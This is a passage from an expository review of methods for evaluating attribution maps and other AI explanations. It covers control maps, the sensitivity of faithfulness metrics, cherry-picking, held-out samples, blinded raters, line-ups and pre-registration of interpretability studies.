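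A dummy can also score well on other kinds of metric because it has exactly the property they measure. The central spot never changes, so it scores perfectly on tests of whether a map stays stable when the image changes slightly. Random numbers do well on the weight randomisation test, which rewards noise. These scores are correct, but they show that stability or sensitivity alone is weak evidence of a good explanation.

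A fixed map can also score better than a random one because people tend to center their subjects when they film. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) included a central map and a random map in tests of video classifiers, using the insertion score minus the deletion score to measure faithfulness. For locations within the frame, on a collection of short clips of hands manipulating objects, the central map scored 0.101, the random map −0.031, Integrated Gradients 0.205 and the best method 0.451. The central map therefore got about half the score of Integrated Gradients without using the model or the video. On COIN, a collection of instructional videos, the central map scored only 0.009, so a control has to be measured again on each dataset.

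The same central map did badly at finding when an action happened. Its peak fell within the correct part of the COIN videos 7 per cent of the time, compared with 44 to 52 per cent for random maps. Layer-CAM, a real method related to Grad-CAM, scored 18 to 37 per cent. Without the random maps for comparison, it would not have been clear that this was worse than chance.

The breast scan study shows how a control can expose a faulty setting. Poolpol and colleagues repeated their deletion test with several replacement values and always included removal in random order as a control. The "black" and "white" replacement values were intensities far outside the range of the scans. They also tried attention masking, which stops the transformer from using the removed patches, so no replacement value is needed. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant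 of Grad-CAM.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as random removal. Removing almost anything disrupted the model, probably because black patches were unlike anything in its training data. Attention masking separated the methods clearly. A paper that reported only the black-patch scores, without the random baseline, could have named Gradient Attention Rollout the best method even though the test barely distinguished it from random removal.

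Poolpol and colleagues also found that the order of the top two methods depended on the protocol. Grad-CAM did better on insertion, 0.637 to 0.621, while Gradient Attention Rollout did better on deletion when only the first 30 per cent of removals counted, 0.110 to 0.117. The uncertainty intervals overlap in both cases, so these reversals are better evidence that the two methods perform similarly than that the metrics conflict.

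Whether the maps were specific to a label had a larger effect. Some methods produce a separate map for each label, while plain attention weights give the same map for every label. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each label-specific method's maps over the three labels, ignoring signs. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind plain attention at 0.407. So part of Grad-CAM's original lead came from using label-specific maps, and a comparison that ignores this difference favours label-specific methods even before any tuning.

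### Writing a metric's weaknesses down

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose that every paper introducing a metric include a one-page card. The card names the property the metric is meant to capture, the metric's assumptions, the models and data it suits, and the evidence that it works. Authors would also have to describe how a method could score well without giving better explanations, when the metric is known to fail, and which metric should take priority if two give conflicting results.

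In their example card, which covers deletion, they warn that a method could score well by choosing pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, since the model's output would then drop for the wrong reason. They also warn about redundant features. If either of two wheels is enough for the label "bicycle", removing one changes little, however important the wheels are.

The example also shows that the template has no field for whether high or low scores are better. It describes a good result as a high score, but researchers usually define deletion so that low scores are better. More importantly, the card documents the metric, not how a particular study used it. An author could cite a perfect card for deletion and still report the best of 18 settings. The card would be most useful to reviewers as a guide to which settings to ask about.

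### Which metrics are hardest to steer

Localisation scores are the hardest to influence through tuning because they have the fewest settings. According to Wickstrøm and colleagues, they usually have one setting or none, while faithfulness metrics have at least three. When Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred their maps, the Pointing Game results changed by less than half a percentage point.

A localisation score resists tuning because it never runs the model on a changed image, so it has no patch size or replacement value to adjust. For the same reason, it cannot show whether the highlighted pixels affected the output. Vandersmissen and Oramas found almost no correlation between the Pointing Game and insertion or deletion, and advise against using it to judge explanations. A localisation test can also be too easy to pass. The boxes in the FAMPE study covered about half of the average photograph,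 so random maps passed 49 per cent of the time.

As a compromise, *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) uses mosaics of two photographs of the target class and two of other classes. It counts positive attribution on the target photographs and negative attribution on the others as correct. Like the grid localisation score, this needs no replacement value, and it tests whether a map distinguishes between classes, which a central spot cannot do. It still assumes that the network takes its evidence for a class from the photographs of that class.

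Fresz and colleagues also borrowed a reliability test from psychology, treating each image as a judge that ranks the methods. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far the judges agree:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance. If these are 0.2 and 0.5, alpha is 0.6. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, so nobody could change the winner by choosing the images. An alpha near 0 means that the choice of images could decide it.

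Faithfulness metrics that remove whole patches seem harder to manipulate through parameter choices than those that remove single pixels. Stassin and colleagues compared how metrics ranked attribution methods under four replacement values for the removed pixels. For Selectivity, a patch-based version of deletion, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) always exceeded 0.85, so at least 92 per cent of pairs of methods kept their order. For pixel-by-pixel deletion it sometimes fell below 0.2, which means that fewer than about 60 per cent of pairs did. But stability doesn't make a metric valid, since Selectivity was also one of the two metrics that ranked random maps well on ResNet-50.

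For vision transformers, attention masking removes the need for a replacement value, so researchers cannot tune one. They still choose the patch size, which part of the curve to count and which label to explain. The method does not work for convolutional networks, which have no attention to mask.

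## Held-out samples and pre-registration

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which rerunning the published code usually failed to expose cherry-picking. Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have changed the model's decision, such as "with €10,000 more income, you would have got the loan".

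### Catching cherry-picking afterwards

In one example, Bob's model denies Alice a loan. Bob says he prefers explanations that change as few features as possible. Changing only Alice's gender would reverse the decision, but Bob shows her an explanation that changes both her income and her years of work. This is cherry-picking because it violates the criterion he stated.

The formal definition starts from every explanation that the models and methods under consideration can produce for an input *x*. A utility function scores these explanations, and a fixed rule breaks ties, so each explanation *e* has a rank. Bob has cherry-picked if

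rank(*e*) > 1

The definition assumes that Bob chose the utility function before he saw the explanations. If he chooses it afterwards, he can often find a defensible one that ranks his preferred explanation first. In a worked example with five explanations, ranking by the number of changed features favoured one that changed gender, while ranking by the overall size of the changes favoured one that did not. Hinns and colleagues use the term "omittance" for hiding part of the real procedure in this way.

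This definition does not cover every problem with attribution maps. Suppose a researcher tries ten random seeds per image, prints the map with the highest insertion score and discloses this. Every printed map has rank 1, but the figure still makes a single run look better than it usually is.

Hinns and colleagues considered three levels of access for an auditor. With full access, the auditor has the stated models, methods, seeds and utility function. With partial access, some of these are missing. At the lowest level, the auditor has only the explanations. The experiments used Adult, a standard dataset of census records, and an explanation method that changes random features until the decision flips. The simulated provider avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

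With full access, the auditor's success depended on which criterion the provider claimed to use. When the provider claimed to minimise the size of the changes, the auditor could detect the cherry-picking from the first ten people. When the claim was about the number of changed features, none of the first ten cases looked wrong, although 8 of the first 100 did. At that rate, an auditor who checks ten random cases finds nothing 43 per cent of the time (0.92¹⁰), and needs 36 cases for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

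Detection was even harder when the seeds were missing. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, one run in each pair with the ban on sensitive features and one without, and averaged each run over 500 people. In 25 pairs, the run with the ban changed fewer features on average, so it looked better by the stated criterion. Detection from the explanations alone was infeasible under almost all realistic conditions.

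Even a perfect rerun shows only that the stated procedure can produce the published explanation, not what else the provider tried. Hinns and colleagues therefore favour constraints set in advance, including declared seeds, computing budgets stated in iterations, and standard procedures for fields such as banking. Their detection rates come from one dataset and mostly one method, but the point about discarded runs applies equally to attribution maps. A reader who runs LIME with the published seed will get the published map, however many other seeds the researcher tried.

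### A protocol for attribution maps

The researcher first divides the images into a tuning sample and a held-out sample, keeping related images together. If photographs of one scene fall on both sides of the split, the researcher is partly tuning on the held-out images. The same applies to medical scans of one patient. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) used 368 edited photographs from 217 background scenes. Treating each scene rather than each photograph as one unit widened the paper's uncertainty intervals by 5 to 64 per cent.

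The researcher can try any lambda, layer or colour scale on the tuning sample, look at every map and revise these choices as often as needed. They then record the final choices and deposit the record somewhere that dates it and prevents changes. The entries below are examples.

| Choice | Frozen entry |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Lambda 0.2, 300 steps and one stated random seed for every image |
| Layer | Last feature maps before the classifier |
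| Colour scale | One range for all maps, set on the tuning sample |
| Metric | Deletion with 16-pixel patches and blurring; random order as a control |
| Exclusions | None; a blank map counts as muddled |
| Sample | 100 held-out images, drawn with a recorded seed |
| Decision rule | Call the method "usually clear" only if the whole interval lies above 50% |

The reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also includes how features are grouped, because attributions for pixels, larger regions and words are not directly comparable.

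The rule for excluding samples can change a result more than any parameter. Kuturin and colleagues compared maps for a detector of AI-generated photographs, using pictures in which an AI tool had edited one region. They scored how well each map's ranking of pixels separated the edited region from the rest. Before any run, they set their code to give a score of zero to blank maps, invalid maps and edits the detector missed. The detector caught only 75 of the 200 edits in the main test. Their best map scored 0.466 when they counted only usable maps, but 0.200 with the zeros included.

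The same experiment shows why a paper should report how many maps each score covers. RISE scored 0.459, almost the same as the winning method, but only 5 of its 200 maps contained any positive attribution, so its score depended on those five. Another method produced a blank map for every image because of a software incompatibility, and the researchers caught this only because they had a rule for checking maps.

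Once the record is in place, the researcher draws the held-out sample, computes one map per image and reports all of them. Suppose raters judge 20 of 100 maps clear. The Wilson interval, a standard range for an underlying share, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of images and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With *p* = 0.20 and *n* = 100, it runs from about 13 to 29 per cent. A trusting reader of the earlier figure with six clear maps would have inferred at least 61 per cent. With 80 clear maps out of 400, the interval narrows to between 16 and 24 per cent.

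A held-out sample can also test a conclusion drawn from the maps, provided the conclusion is first stated as a prediction that could fail. *XAI-Refine* (2026) describes a system that does this for a model that estimates age from brain data. The multi-run version averages the importance of each connection over five training runs and keeps the top 1 per cent. It then freezes a claim about a connection only if at least four runs agree on whether strengthening it raises or lowers the estimate. The full version also requires the claim to pass an intervention test in at least four runs. A frozen claim counts as confirmed only if the connection stays in the top 5 per cent on test data and its effect has the same direction.

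### When each image gets its own setting

Some methods, such as occlusion, work best with a different setting for each image. For these methods, the researcher has to freeze the rule that selects the setting, rather than a single value.

The method discussed earlier produces clear-looking maps only by luck, 5 per cent of the time. A researcher could set aside 100 images, open them only once, then try ten settings on each and keep the best-looking map. If the settings succeed independently, about 40 images will get a clear map, a success rate of 40 per cent with an interval of 31 to 50 per cent. The held-out sample gives no protection here because the researcher chose the settings after seeing its maps.

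A program must be able to carry out a frozen rule without anyone looking at the maps. An example is "Try these ten values, keep the map with the highest insertion score, and take the smallest value if there is a tie." If insertion scores are unrelated to clarity here, this rule yields about five clear maps. Yavari and colleagues built a selector of this kind for alpha.

A rule can also select for appearance, for example by keeping the most compact of the ten maps. If it produced clear maps for 40 of 100 held-out images, the researcher could accurately report a 40 per cent rate for the whole procedure, but the clarity would still come from choosing among ten maps. Applying the same rule to a network with random weights would reveal this, provided the rule also chooses from ten maps per image there.

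### Raters who do not know the method

The person who tuned a method should not be the one who counts how many of its maps are clear. Bhusal and colleagues showed each rater 60 maps in random order without saying which model had produced each one. Hiding the method is harder because anyone who works in the field will recognise Grad-CAM's soft blobs, so using raters with no stake in the result is a better safeguard than hiding the method's name.

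The researcher should also mix in maps from a network with random weights, made from the same photographs with the same settings. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this control. Suppose raters call 20 of the 100 maps from the trained network clear. If they also call 18 of 100 control maps clear, the clarity comes mostly from the photograph and the method. If they call only two control maps clear, training made a visible difference, though the maps could still be unfaithful.

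Asking raters a question with a known answer gives stronger evidence than asking whether a map is clear. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) used such a question in its experiment with captioned pictures, and workers did little better than guessing which concept mattered more to the network. Whenever one of the two attribution methods conveyed the right concept, the other did not. A researcher free to pick the method afterwards could have reported a success in each of those cases, so the pre-registered plan has to name the method as well as the question.

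### Line-ups

Statisticians can use the line-up protocol, which Buja and colleagues proposed in 2009, to test by eye whether a pattern in a graph is real. *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) compares it to a police line-up. The researcher hides the plot of the real data among plots of simulated data that contain no real pattern, and an observer tries to pick it out. With *m* plots in total, a random guess is right with probability 1/*m*. Researchers usually add 19 simulated plots, according to *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), which makes the probability 1 in 20, or 0.05.

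Nobody seems to have published a line-up of attribution maps, but the adaptation is simple. The researcher takes a held-out photograph, computes the trained network's map, and computes 19 more from copies of the network with different random weights. All 20 maps use the frozen settings and colour scale. Observers who have never seen the real map then choose the one that differs most from the others. If *K* observers guess independently, the chance that at least *x* choose the real map is

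*P* = Σ C(*K*, *i*) (1/20)ⁱ (19/20)ᴷ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *x* to *K*

where C(*K*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* observers from *K*. For five observers, *P* is 0.023 if two are right and 0.001 if three are. One strange control map could mislead all five in the same way, so each observer should see a different set of controls.

*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) cites experiments on simple regression in which people using line-ups detected an effect about as reliably as a t-test, the standard numerical test. It notes that a line-up is generally unnecessary where a numerical test exists. For attribution maps, a line-up would suit claims about appearance that no score captures well.

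Seeing the control maps can also be instructive. *The Landscape of College-level Data Visualization Courses* (2024) reports that students who try line-ups of geographic maps are often surprised by how much clustering appears in random ones. Researchers can also ask observers why they made their choice. An observer could choose correctly because "it looks less grainy" or because "it highlights the dog's head", but these reasons would support different conclusions about the method.

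However, *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis* (2021) warns against treating a line-up as an unbiased statistical test, because the result also depends on the observers' eyesight and the design of the plots. An attribution map can pass because of any visible effect of training, even one unrelated to what the model used for this photograph. A faithful map can also fail if untrained networks happen to highlight the same object, which was Yona and Greenfeld's objection to the randomisation tests. The researcher could test a narrower question by using different controls, for example by hiding the map for "dog" among the same trained network's maps for 19 other labels.

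### Pre-registered interpretability studies

Pre-registration became common in psychology after many published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes a large 2015 project in which only 36 per cent of the replications reported significant results, compared with 97 per cent of the original studies. Pre-registered studies have since tended to report smaller effects and more null results. Less cherry-picking would produce this pattern, though researchers who pre-register may also differ from those who don't.

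Vaccaro argues that the risk is greatest when a study has many defensible versions and each is easy to run. Studies of attribution maps meet both conditions. To illustrate the risk, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models' estimates drift towards a number they have just been given. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

Several interpretability studies from 2026 were pre-registered, including Mahale's grid of circuits. The clearest reversal is in Richards (2026), *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* Holonomy measures how far a small frame of reference has rotated after being carried around a loop. Richards studied it in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, and predicted more rotation on planes defined by two active features than on planes defined by one active and one inactive feature. In the plan, Richards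 required a difference of at least 25 per cent, or 0.223 on a logarithmic scale.

The measured difference was −0.294, with a 95 per cent interval of −0.440 to −0.149, so planes with two active features had about a quarter less rotation. Without a registered prediction, Richards could have presented this as the expected result. A second prediction also failed, and a third was judged "undefined" because the planes being compared did not overlap enough in size. Richards had revised the design once, before collecting the experimental data, and recorded the change. Registering the plan could not explain the reversal, but a later check suggested that measurement distortion might account for part of it.

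In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) studied automated tests in which a language model reads a description of a feature and judges whether marked words in a text fit it. In a widely used collection of these tests, most of the answers could be guessed from the position of the marks. Chen registered a test of whether this flaw changed the ranking of features. Scores on the flawed texts correlated more strongly with scores on clean texts (rank correlation 0.73) than with the position clue (0.51), so Chen recorded the verdict as "ranking harm not shown". This was one of three outcomes logged as "not shown".

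Chen then tried the decision rule on invented rankings that mixed the clue with the clean scores. The rule did not detect harm until the clue's weight reached 0.6, so the real test could have missed a smaller effect. A second result was "not shown" because the sample was too small to tell whether the flaw changed which description scored best. The third "not shown" result concerned a small model that Chen trained on the flawed texts. Under the plan, the model would count as relying on the flaw only if it kept at least half its score without a description and lost at least half on clean texts. It lost 63 per cent on clean texts but kept only 12 per cent without a description.

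Studies with many predictions need a way to keep track of them. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models retain during training, lists each prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. It also names seven results that would count heavily against its hypotheses, and two of those results occurred. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also lists the outcome of every registered prediction, and reports the size of any clear trend that missed its threshold.

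A registered test can be faulty. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, looked for values that language models compute without writing them down. The first version of one test failed on a case where the model was certainly computing the value. Merin worked out why, designed a replacement, froze it, and then tried it on two new cases with known answers. It passed both. It raised no false alarms in 420 new simulations, although a later set produced one in 270. Merin disclosed that the successful test was the second attempt, and that a control model was replaced because it was too inaccurate.

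None of these studies concerns attribution maps, and no fully pre-registered study of the quality of attribution maps seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Kuturin and colleagues come closest, but they describe only the zero scores and the grouping of edits by size as pre-registered. They report choosing their preferred map in three steps, starting with the method that had the best faithfulness score. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) registered a target of at least 40 eligible participants per group before testing whether attribution maps helped people predict a classifier's answers. That target limits the researchers' freedom to decide when to stop recruiting, but not which maps to show.

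### Objections to fixing everything in advance

Before writing a plan, researchers can look for unexpected patterns in the tuning sample, and they can still run analyses later that the plan does not include. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers label each analysis as confirmatory or exploratory and disclose what they tried beforehand. Testing fifteen versions before registering one is legitimate, but researchers should tell readers they did so, because they may have chosen the version that gave the expected result.

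The objection is stronger when data are scarce. Poolpol and colleagues had 116 test scans. Splitting them in half would leave 58 held-out scans. If 12 of those had clear maps, the interval for the proportion of clear maps would run from 12 to 33 per cent. Researchers in this position may do better to use all the scans for exploration, say so, and leave confirmation to another hospital.

Researchers can also write a plan, or at least submit it, after they know the results. *Feedback of peripheral saccade targets to early foveal cortex*, a brain-imaging study, had a plan that was written before data collection but mistakenly not submitted until after the manuscript. The paper cites timestamps on the registration website as proof that the plan was not altered. An independent website's record is reasonable evidence, and it is stronger than dates in a researcher's own version-control history,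 which the researcher can change.

Even a genuine registration date proves less for attribution maps than for an experiment on people, because the researcher can compute every held-out map in seconds, look at them all, and then register a plan to suit them. One defence is to take the sampling seed from a number that does not exist yet, such as the result of a public lottery the following week. The researcher could still look at all the maps beforehand but couldn't control which 100 maps readers would see. Using photographs taken after the registration date would be safer still.

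Pre-registering a bad metric does not improve it. In Chen's study, a rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked, without reading the description, had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software, and under a more cautious assumption the rule scored 0.880. A study that registered this test in advance would have reported its scores honestly, but they would have been weak evidence about the descriptions.

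Kuturin and colleagues also found that, on an earlier version of their detector, filling deleted regions with an average colour instead of a blur reversed the apparent advantage of a whole family of methods over random maps. In the Pointing Game, an edge filter that never used the detector scored 0.650, ahead of occlusion at 0.605. A plan should therefore include several replacement values and require a method to beat the best control map made without the model.

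A held-out sample cannot reveal a flaw it shares with the tuning sample. The first detector that Kuturin and colleagues built scored 0.9999 out of 1 on held-out products. Its score fell to 0.7254 when they converted the AI-generated pictures to the file format of the real ones. The detector had mostly learned to recognise the format, which differed between real and generated pictures in both samples.

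Held-out data also become less reliable with reuse. Suppose a researcher tests ten versions of a method on the same 100 images, and each version truly gives clear maps 20 per cent of the time. If the results are independent, the highest-scoring version will show about 26 clear maps on average. If the versions are similar, that average will be somewhat lower.

The remedy is to use a new sample for each test. ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would provide 500 separate samples of 100, but a set of 116 breast scans would provide only one. A public benchmark can become a less reliable test even if each team uses it only once, because later teams build on the methods that scored well on it.
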